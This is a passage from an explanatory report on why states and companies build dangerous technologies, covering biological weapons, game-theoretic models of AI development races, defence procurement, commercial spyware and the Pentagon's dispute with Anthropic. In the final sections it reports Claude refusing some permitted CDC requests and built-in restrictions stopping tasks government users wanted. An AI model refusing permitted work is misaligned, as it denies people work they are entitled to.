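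Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warns against relying on medical defences to convince states that an attack would fail. Those defences are generally weak, so advertising them as the main deterrent could encourage an attacker. She prefers to emphasise how much the weapons cost to obtain compared with what they offer. Emma Curran and Nir Eyal propose a similar approach for pathogens enhanced to cause pandemics, which they think are too uncontrollable to help any state attack or deter an enemy. Persuasion costs little and does not depend on catching anyone, but it would not affect a government that wants a weapon for assassinations.

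### Why terrorist groups are different

Most of the evidence that states don't want biological weapons comes from governments with territory, populations and armies to protect. A group that wants to kill as many people as possible may not care whether it can control a disease or whether its own members survive. Penalties used against states also mean little to a group with no territory or economy to lose.

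Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with apocalyptic beliefs, attempted several large biological attacks in the 1990s, all of which failed. In Singer's formula, the cult had plenty of intent but too little capability, whereas many states could carry out such attacks but have little intent to do so. Yassif, Korol and Kane therefore recommend keeping materials, equipment and expertise away from such groups, though they think this would fail against states.

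Nobody knows how many groups have this intent. Yassif and her co-authors quote an estimate that 3,000 named apocalyptic groups once existed, but a group can believe the world will end without wanting to cause it. Cross and Carus agree that only apocalyptic groups are likely to want a pandemic, and report that extensive searches have not identified any such group today. A search for known groups could easily miss a new one or a single person.

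Advances in AI and biology could therefore matter more for terrorism than for state programmes, because they might reduce the shortage of skill that has held terrorist groups back. Cross and Carus wrote in October 2025 that AI's effect on people with little or moderate skill was still "untested and unproven". Evidence that governments find the weapons useless does not help settle that question, because a group like Aum Shinrikyo would want them anyway.

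## How rivalry between developers changes the decision

Soviet officials enlarged their biological weapons programme partly because they suspected the United States of keeping a secret one. Suspicion of this kind can lead a developer to build something it would otherwise have left alone, because it expects that doing nothing may leave a rival as the only owner of a powerful technology, rather than leave the world as it is.

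Suppose a weapon would cost a state 30 and give it an advantage worth 20. If its rival won't build one, the state has no reason to build it. But if the rival had the weapon and the state did not, the state would lose 50 in security. Building its own would restore the balance, so it makes sense to spend 30 to avoid losing 50. The state doesn't need to be sure of the rival's plans. With these numbers, building is the better choice once the chance that the rival will build exceeds one in three. If both states reason this way, each spends 30 on a weapon it would not have built without the rivalry.

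In 1942, physicists working on the American atomic bomb worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy life on Earth. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that Arthur Compton, a project leader, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of ending humanity. He later agreed to continue if the chance was below about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Polborn calls that precision a fantasy, because the main uncertainty was whether the physicists' model was right. Hitler decided not to pursue a bomb, and his armaments minister, Albert Speer, wrote that a similar fear contributed. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, attribute the American decision partly to fear of a German bomb, so the Americans were to some extent racing a rival that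 had dropped out. Fear of Germany can't be the whole explanation, because the Americans tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

### Military-economic adaptationism

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, calls his general theory of why rivalry matters military-economic adaptationism. He developed it in response to scholars who study single inventions closely and conclude that people's ideas and decisions determine what becomes of a technology. Dafoe agrees that people make these choices but thinks competition determines which ones last.

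The theory starts from the fact that some groups adopt a new technology and others ignore it. But every group needs resources to sustain its way of life, and competes for them with its neighbours through trade and sometimes war. If one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, the others eventually have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Dafoe said that technology creates new possibilities and military and economic competition forces people to pursue them.

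Most groups adopt the technology before a rival conquers them, because their leaders imagine what a stronger rival could do. This makes the theory hard to check against a single decision, since a historian may find leaders talking about progress or national greatness even when no war is near. Dafoe compares the problem to explaining the level of the sea. Waves from wind and thrown stones are visible up close, but measuring the level in many places shows that it follows the moon. The effect of competition is likewise easier to see across many countries and long periods.

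His clearest case is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa government brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, and Japan did without guns for about two centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. After some 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Japan had held out for so long partly because it was an island and hard to invade. The theory, like Bostrom's completion conjecture, has no time limit, so a prediction made in 1650 that competition would force Japan to adopt guns would have been right, but only after about two hundred years.

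In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad apply similar reasoning to modern states, which get most of their technology from abroad. They argue that leaders do more to speed up adoption when competition between states leaves their country vulnerable to attack or coercion. Dafoe concedes that military competition has declined greatly in the modern era, although politicians still respond to claims that their country is falling behind an adversary.

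The theory predicts spread only for technologies that give an advantage, so it is consistent with the history of radiological weapons, which three states tested but none is known to have deployed. But as with Bostrom's claim about commercial potential, a forecaster has to judge the advantage before looking at the outcome.

### A game with two developers

A small game shows how the same pressure affects two developers deciding how fast to work. Each can be careful or hasty, and the winner gets a prize worth 100. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a hasty developer beats a careful one 90 per cent of the time. A careful developer never causes a disaster, while a hasty winner causes one 10 per cent of the time. If a disaster happens, the prize is destroyed and each developer loses 100.

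If both developers are careful, each expects a payoff of 50. If only one is hasty, it wins safely 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and causes a disaster 9 per cent of the time, so it expects 81 − 9 = 72. Its careful rival wins 10 per cent of the time and suffers the same disasters, so it expects 10 − 9 = 1. If both are hasty, each wins safely 45 per cent of the time and a disaster happens 10 per cent of the time, so each expects 45 − 10 = 35.

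| What a developer expects | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| If it is careful | 50 | 1 |
| If it is hasty | 72 | 35 |

Each developer does better by rushing, whatever the rival does, so both rush and each gets 35 instead of the 50 they would each get if both took care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even if neither developer is reckless by nature. Without a rival, either developer would take care, because it would expect 100 from taking care and 80 from rushing.

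The outcome can change if each side loses more in a disaster. If that loss is D, then against a careful rival, care brings 50 and haste brings 81 − 0.09D, so care is better once D exceeds about 344. Against a hasty rival, care brings 10 − 0.09D and haste brings 45 − 0.1D, so haste remains better until D reaches 3,500. In that case, care reduces the chance of disaster only from 10 to 9 per cent, and the developer gives up 35 of its expected winnings.

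If D, each side's loss from a disaster, is between about 344 and 3,500, mutual care and mutual haste are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each developer believes about the other. When D is 1,000, a developer should be careful as long as it thinks the chance that its rival is hasty is below about 70 per cent. When D is 500, the limit is about 32 per cent. Two developers who both dread a disaster may therefore rush because each thinks the other is rushing, and good evidence that both are being careful could stop them. If D is below about 344, such evidence would not help, because each would take advantage of a careful rival, so they would need an enforceable agreement.

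D includes only the developer's own loss. If a company has limited assets, even a catastrophe that killed millions of strangers might fall in the range where haste is always to the company's advantage, unless its managers also considered the danger to themselves.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that even an enormous potential disaster would not slow the race to build artificial general intelligence. The reasoning is that a disaster would hurt every developer, so the harm appears in all their payoffs and cancels out when one of them decides whether to wait. The worked game comes close to this result when the rival is hasty, because care then barely changes the risk. But if the rival is careful, a disaster can happen only if this developer rushes, so the harm no longer cancels out. The bleak conclusion therefore depends on the belief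 that someone else will deploy the technology anyway.

### Frustrated laggards and safety research

Stafford and his co-authors drop the assumption that the two sides are equal. In their model, two states compete to be the first to use a new technology for strategic advantage. Each state moves through three levels of knowledge at random over time. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the top level can deploy the technology without risk, which gives both a reason to wait.

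In the model, a disaster does 1 unit of harm to each state, and losing the race does the loser between 0 and 1 units of harm, an amount the researchers call enmity. Both states would therefore always rather lose the race than suffer a disaster. Greater enmity sometimes increases the overall risk and never reduces it. For example, the researchers think Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up with a new American weapon, while Russia might.

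A close race can be safer than an unequal one. A trailing state whose technology hardly works will wait, because cutting corners would not help it win. If its technology has a decent chance of working and it badly wants to avoid losing, it may deploy before it knows how to do so safely. The leader may then take more risks too, to finish before the trailing state causes a disaster. If the trailing state caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better, and the overall risk would fall.

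Safety research can also increase the total risk of disaster. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and each use of the most powerful version of the technology carries a somewhat more than 20 per cent chance of disaster. Both states can then hold back from using that version until one of them has mastered the technology. If safety research reduced the chance to just under 17 per cent, both states would use their most powerful version at every stage and the total risk would rise, an effect called risk compensation. A much larger improvement in safety would reduce the total risk even with both states using the technology freely.

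These results describe the safest stable outcome for each set of numbers, so real outcomes might be less safe. States may also misjudge who is ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) note in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability, which increases the risk. A state that learns it is far behind may give up, which reduces the risk.

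### How many rivals are most dangerous

In Polborn's model, each developer chooses how tightly to restrain its technology. Looser restraint makes the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown limit the technology destroys everyone. Whether anyone crosses the limit depends only on the least restrained developer, so the others gain nothing by being more careful than that developer. In equilibrium they all choose the same level of restraint, and the most eager developer's preferences determine which levels are stable.

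The table below applies Polborn's formula to a case in which the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm a catastrophe would cause. A developer whose technology is 10 per cent more powerful than its only rival's wins 57 per cent of the time in the middle column and 95 per cent in the right-hand column.

| Number of developers | Chance of catastrophe if a small lead helps a little | Chance of catastrophe if a small lead is nearly decisive |
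|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

A developer with no rivals would run no risk in this example. Two developers are the worst case, because a small increase in power is more likely to beat one rival than several. The table gives the best stable outcomes. It is also stable for every developer to be as reckless as possible, since one that held back alone would fall behind without making anyone safer.

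Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds instead that each AI company races harder when it has more competitors. Polborn assumes that all developers face the same unknown limit, so another developer at the same level of restraint adds no danger. Gan treats each company's research as a separate source of danger. If the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same regardless of the number of companies, each company contributes less as more join and has less reason to slow down. If every new company adds as much danger as the last, individual companies may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. An analyst therefore needs to know how a disaster would happen before deciding whether more competitors make it more likely.

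Gan also estimates how much competition might speed up AI development. In the estimate, three companies put half their computing power into making models more capable, and take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on that share, set at the level best for the companies jointly, would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan repeats the analysis with 25 per cent in place of 75.

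In the main version of the model, the contest for commercial leadership accounts for most of the difference in risk. Impatience and indifference to other companies' losses could not make companies race that fast. But Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore estimates how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, but cannot confirm that it is that strong. The model also implies that a company that slows down alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed training its next AI model, achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly.

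### Trust and secrecy

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and he said he thought so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models what prevents companies in this position from pausing.

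Suppose two firms improve a technology until each decides to stop for good. Each improvement raises a firm's profits but risks ending both firms' profits for ever. Once its rival has stopped, a firm continues until the risk of disaster exceeds the percentage gain in its future profits. For example, it would work another month if that raised its future profits by 3 per cent and carried a 2 per cent risk of disaster. If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, they will take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but neither will go beyond a certain limit.

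If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may continue until disaster, because neither can count on the other to respond in time. They also always race to disaster if each thinks it quite likely that the other will never stop. With more trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, and with a great deal of trust, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring does not always help, because a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first.

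In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later model by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and start again. The model assumes that safety research advances steadily and that danger arises only when the leading firm gets ahead of that research. As in the worked game, there are three ranges. Firms race if the danger is low, keep pace with safety research if it is high, and can settle stably on either course if it is in between. Faster progress in safety and more patient firms both make restraint easier to sustain. Secrecy makes it harder, because a firm that can hide a new model for longer can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

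Gan argues that if every company published its findings on capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that suited them as a group. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

People may not behave as carefully as the firms in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step by choosing safe development or one and a half by choosing unsafe development. Unsafe development also paid more immediately, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. After five rounds, the race could end at any time.

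The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and expected attitudes to risk to predict behaviour, but they found no significant evidence of either effect. They then looked for other patterns and found that players were considerably more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Falling behind seemed to have a similar effect, but the evidence was weaker and depended on the statistical model. Since a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to a reckless rival than of how they treat a shared catastrophe.

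### Commercial and military races

Competing companies can usually share a market. The second-best software company can still make money, so a small lead may be worth less than in a war. A state that loses a military race may fear for its survival, which raises enmity. But governments may overestimate what the winner gains. According to a passage quoted by the Dupuy Institute, which studies military history, no new weapon except nuclear weapons changed the balance of power until armed forces had built new tactics around it. If so, a country that gets a weapon second may still have time to catch up.

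AI offers both commercial and military advantages. In 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an earlier interview, Dafoe said that the economic incentives to develop AI were much greater than for most other dual-use technologies. Nuclear energy was useful, he said, but AI could transform every part of the economy. A government that gave up advanced AI to avoid an arms race would therefore give up large economic benefits as well as a weapon.

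Commercial races also tend to have more competitors than military races between great powers, which often have only two, the most dangerous number in Polborn's model. In AI, several American companies are racing one another while their government worries about China. A rule that slowed all the American companies equally could end their race with one another and still leave the government afraid of losing to China.

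Companies can make binding deals more easily because a government can impose the same limit on every company in its territory. Competition law may prevent companies from agreeing on a limit themselves. Voluntary promises may not cover speed at all. For example, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which five AI developers, including OpenAI and Google, signed with the chipmaker Nvidia in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects the audits to reduce risk somewhat but not to slow the race, since each company still gains as much from speeding up.

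No government can enforce a deal between states, so each side has to want to keep it. *IAEA Solution* (2022) considers a bargain like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which nuclear states share civilian technology with countries that promise not to pursue nuclear weapons. The leader in a future race might share some of its technology in return for restraint. In Stafford and colleagues' model, this could dissuade a laggard that was ready to gamble on an unsafe version, but it could also make a laggard that had been too weak to compete willing to gamble. Both sides would also need some way to check compliance. The Soviet Union, for example, expanded its biological weapons programme after joining a treaty that had no inspections.

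### Criticism of race arguments

Some critics object that talk of a race helps to cause one. In the worked game, whether it does depends on how much each side would lose in a disaster. If each would lose 1,000, a speech that raised each developer's estimate that the other was hasty from 60 to 80 per cent would make two careful developers hasty. If each would lose only 100, both would rush whatever anyone said.

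Critics also say that describing advanced AI as inevitable keeps citizens from imagining alternatives. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that people who want to shape history need an accurate idea of what is possible, so they can work where their effort will have a lasting effect. This is a good reason to study competitive pressure, but it does not justify assuming that a rival is racing, an assumption that the history of the atomic bomb shows can be badly wrong.

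*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would defeat its own purpose. Governments would race because they expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage. But a rival that expected the same might attack before the leader finished, and haste would make the leader more likely to lose control of the system. In the worked game, this means that D is much higher than racing governments assume. A higher D could make mutual care stable, but unless it were above 3,500, the governments would still have to believe that their rivals were being careful.

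Other critics focus more on how companies and politicians use the idea of a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a widespread belief that countries must give up safety rules to win. OpenAI, for example, warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states said the country would lose to China without it.

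Abiri argues that this belief depends on three assumptions: that a lead in AI will last, that regulation slows companies down substantially, and that moving faster makes a country safer. Against the first, Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. Against the second, Abiri says that companies find well-designed rules helpful and that environmental standards helped create the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. Against the third, weaker rules could make a country less safe by helping adversaries spread disinformation and small groups develop biological weapons.

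The shrinking gap is good evidence against sacrificing safety for a permanent lead. But a government whose rival is only months behind could conclude that it must not slow down at all. The evidence on innovation is less convincing because, as Abiri notes, much of the research concerns environmental regulation. Rules also differ in how much they slow companies down. An audit may take little time, whereas a limit on computing power is meant to delay development.

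A race argument can be correct even if a company benefits from it, and companies can benefit from arguments for restraint too. Fudenberg and Koh report that after Amodei called in September 2026 for slowing AI development and other industry leaders supported him, critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. A forecaster should therefore look for evidence of what a rival is buying, building and testing, and give less weight to claims from people who want funding or lighter regulation. Even direct evidence can mislead, as it probably misled Soviet officials about American interest in radiological weapons.

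## When armed forces and spy agencies buy from private firms

States that compete for military advantage rarely develop all their technology themselves. They pay companies to invent it, and they buy products that companies first made for civilian customers. Companies also sell civilian versions of technology that a defence ministry paid for. There can therefore be both commercial and military motives for building the same technology, and an analyst who considers only one motive may misjudge who will build it and who could stop it.

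Military money has often led to civilian products. For example, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bottom up reforms to open up defense research contracting* that Pentagon funding helped to develop jet engines. Armed forces have also adopted commercial inventions, such as the steam engine and electric power. The transistor moved in both directions. The US Army supported it early on, civilian companies then made it cheap and powerful, and armed forces later used it in precision weapons.

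### Electricity, submarines and AI

Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology improves many military activities a little, whereas a single new weapon improves one a lot. It also makes factories more productive, so a country can produce more arms of every kind. The full effect takes decades, because armed forces first have to retrain people and reorganise.

Their main evidence is the history of electricity up to the First World War. Many people expected electrical weapons. The inventor of the Gatling gun thought a powerful electrical weapon would bring world peace, and in 1911 a magazine predicted that by 1950 armies would blow up each other's ammunition with invisible currents. But armies and navies mostly got searchlights, telephones, radio and better systems for aiming guns. Electrified factories later mattered at least as much. American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft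 in the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined.

Armed forces were slow to adopt even useful equipment. The US Navy could have started adopting radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Armed forces also struggled to keep skilled people. In the years before 1914, the US Army paid an electrician-sergeant roughly $40 a month, while civilian employers paid about $100 for similar skills.

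Civilian companies employed most of the engineers and made most of the equipment, so Ding and Dafoe expected armed forces to benefit most from electricity in countries with a strong civilian electrical industry. They compare Britain, which had one, with Russia, which did not. The Russian military tried hard to catch up by paying for research, training scientists and subsidising companies, but Russian industry still depended on foreign suppliers for critical parts. In 1914, German forces captured 100,000 Russian soldiers at the Battle of Tannenberg. They had access to detailed Russian marching orders, partly because the Russians lacked the equipment and knowledge to encrypt their messages.

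Russia did much better with submarines, which required a narrower set of skills. In the Baltic, one class of Russian submarine sank eight merchant boats in 1916–17, and British submarines sank 15 in all. Ding and Dafoe argue from this that general poverty or bad organisation can't explain Russia's failure with electricity. The comparison helps their case, but a poor country may be able to run a few submarines well and still struggle with anything its whole army has to use. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that one historical case is limited evidence.

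Other political scientists, including Horowitz and Daniel Drezner, expect general-purpose technologies to spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak armed forces, because companies sell to almost anyone. Ding and Dafoe reply that buying one generator does not electrify an army. Both views could be right, since a weak state might get one dangerous application quickly but take decades to modernise the rest of its forces. That one application may be what matters to an analyst of catastrophic risk.

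Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI from breakthroughs in the early 2010s. If AI follows electricity's timetable, its full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They expect AI to matter more for intelligence, communications, logistics and decision-making than for autonomous weapons, and they warn that nobody can foresee most of its uses.

Some military use has come much sooner. The American military used advanced AI tools in this year's conflict with Iran, with humans making the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026). This is consistent with the theory, which allows for early successes. Russia, for example, jammed Japanese radio in 1904, long before electrical systems had spread through its forces. But unlike a generator, AI can do some of the programming, planning and training that adoption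 requires, so the 2050s may well be too late an estimate.

### Letting firms propose what to build

Military buyers usually start by writing down what they want, but a defence ministry may not know what it could buy if the most useful technology is in civilian companies. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Up Military Innovation*, studied what happened when the US Air Force let companies make the suggestions instead.

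The Air Force gives research grants to small businesses. Traditionally, it held a separate competition for each product it wanted, such as a coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. Both kinds used the same review process, in which three evaluators scored each proposal independently and the highest totals won.

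Howell and colleagues compared firms that scored just above the cutoff for a grant with firms that scored just below it. Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, because better firms win more grants and would probably have done better anyway. Near the cutoff, which side a firm fell on was close to chance, so later differences between the two groups are probably due to the grant. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The main sample contained 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won a grant from the programme before. The researchers followed them until early 2023.

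| Effect of winning on the chance that a firm later... | Open competition | Competition for a specified product |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a military contract outside the grant programme | Up 11.4 percentage points | No significant effect |
| Raises venture capital | Up 12 points | No significant effect |
| Gets a patent | Up 8.9 points | Possibly lower |
| Gets a patent of above-average originality | Up 7 points | No significant effect |
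| Wins further grants from the programme | No effect | Probably higher |

The effect on military contracts is large, since only about a sixth of the firms in the sample got one. Grant size doesn't explain it, because the first open grants were worth about $50,000 and the traditional ones $150,000. The researchers think firms knew of uses for their technology that the Air Force had not considered. A grant also gave firms evidence to show investors that a very large customer was interested.

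The open competitions attracted different firms, including more that already had venture capital, which could have explained the results. So the researchers looked separately at 507 firms that had applied to a competition for a specified product before they entered an open one. For these firms, winning an open grant still raised the chance of a military contract by about 15 percentage points. The effect on venture capital was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for the firms' age, size and technology, so that result may depend more on who applies. Within the traditional programme, winning a grant increased patenting more when the Air Force had described the product loosely.

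Anduril, a maker of military software and drones, won its first US government contract through an open competition in 2019. By 2023 it had contracts worth at least $756 million, and in 2024 the Air Force chose it over Boeing and Lockheed Martin as one of two companies to build a new drone aircraft. Anduril already had venture capital when it won the 2019 contract, so it might have succeeded anyway.

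The results mean that a published list of military requirements can be a poor guide to what armed forces will buy. Evangelista found a similar pattern in American nuclear weapons, where researchers and officers proposed an idea and then looked for support, but the proposal may now come from a company with a civilian product. Open competitions are also spreading. In 2022 Congress told every part of the Defense Department with a small-business grant programme to hold them.

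The estimates have wide margins of error, and one of the four researchers worked for the Air Force. The study counts contracts, patents and investment, which measure whether a technology found a buyer or backer, not how well it works in a war or how much harm it could do.

### Whether defence research draws in private money

The Air Force study concerned small grants to small firms. Across a whole industry, government money might replace private research, because companies use it for work they would have paid for anyway. Or it might encourage companies to spend more, for example by paying for laboratories and training that they can use in other projects.

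Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, tested this by comparing changes in government research funding with later changes in private spending, using data on industries in OECD countries and firms in France. Governments may favour industries that are already growing, which would make public money look more effective than it is. The researchers therefore used predicted changes in defence research funding, since defence budgets depend more on wars and politics than on a particular industry's performance.

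In the 2019 version of the study, Moretti and colleagues found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research raised privately funded research by 5 to 6 per cent. Suppose a government spends $100 million on research in the aircraft industry and companies spend $300 million. If the government added $10 million, companies would add $15 million to $18 million. The researchers also found that the extra private research raised productivity and that companies in the same industry abroad increased their research.

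Much of what looks like commercial research may therefore exist because of earlier military spending, sometimes by another country's government. But this result is an average, so some kinds of defence funding may not work. Howell and colleagues found that grants for specified products did little, which is compatible with this result because large development contracts may affect an industry very differently from small grants.

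A rising defence budget alone does not predict more private research either, because the estimate is for all government research money in an industry, and a government may pay for defence research by cutting civilian research. Across the OECD countries, defence research budgets grew in 2024 while total government research budgets shrank.

### Commercial spyware

Spyware companies, which Google calls commercial surveillance vendors, sell the ability to break into other people's phones and computers. They often rely on zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has released a fix.

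Google security researchers counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). For the first time since Google began tracking zero-days, they attributed more to surveillance vendors than to state espionage groups.

The difference was small. Google firmly attributed 15 zero-days to vendors and 12 to states, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026). The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) also includes likely cases, which brings the totals to 18 and 15. Google attributed another nine to criminals seeking money. It could not attribute the remaining 48, more than half of the 90, so states may have used more zero-days than vendors did.

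Google's counting method may also overstate the vendors' share. Vendors concentrate on phones and web browsers, and breaking into a phone can take three or more flaws, each of which Google counts separately. Google can count only flaws that someone has detected and disclosed. It attributed five zero-days to North Korean groups in 2024 and none in 2025, but the drop could reflect better concealment or chance as easily as a loss of interest.

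Clement Lecigne, a Google security engineer, told The Record that most of the companies his team tracks "primarily sell to nation-states", so even a clear lead for vendors would not mean that states had become less important. An analyst who classified zero-days by developer would see a shift from state to commercial activity, although governments were still paying for most of it.

Vendors can increase the number of governments that acquire a technology. Suppose a tool for breaking into phones costs $50 million to develop, and ten governments would each pay $10 million for it. None of them would develop it alone, but a company that sold it to all ten would make a $50 million profit. An analyst who assessed each government separately would wrongly conclude that nobody would build it. The same could happen with any expensive technology that many governments want but none wants enough to pay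 for alone.

A vendor also has less reason than a spy agency to limit how many users a hacking tool has. Each extra user makes it more likely that someone will discover the flaw the tool exploits and fix it, so an agency with its own tool usually does best to keep it secret. A vendor faces the same risk but earns money from each sale. Charrier and colleagues conclude that vendors are giving more customers access to zero-days than ever before, and that some customers have used them in ways that erode civil liberties and human rights. The people whose phones these customers break into are not the vendor's customers, so the harm to them is external.

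### The Pentagon's demand to Anthropic

Spyware companies exist to supply what governments want. A company with a large civilian business can more easily refuse a government's demands, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows what may happen when one does.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users faced fewer restrictions than the public. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon was using its models, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's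 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, instructed officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

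Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation for suppliers that might expose the military to sabotage or spying. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential.

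Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon sent formal notice of the supply-chain label in early March, and Anthropic sued.

### What each side argued

Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. Amodei said the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier.

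The government objected to a supplier having any say over lawful operations. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. At a hearing in May, a government lawyer said the company was in effect demanding "an operational veto" and its software might contain restrictions the government did not know about (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses.

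The worry about hidden restrictions has some basis, because training can make a model refuse requests that the contract allows. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But every company trains its models, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

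### Two rulings under two laws

The Pentagon had applied the label under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, which it wrote after it had already taken two of the three measures it was defending. Lin noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic right after calling it a danger, and told the company they were "very close".

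On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulation. According to Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the judges also mentioned that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users wanted, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly restricted model might shut down in the middle of an operation.

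Lin blocked the ban covering the whole government and the order that stopped contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, but the appeals court left in place a label that keeps Claude out of the military's systems and contractors' work for the military. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

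Neither case can force the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and that she objected to the wider penalties.

### Other suppliers and the price of refusing

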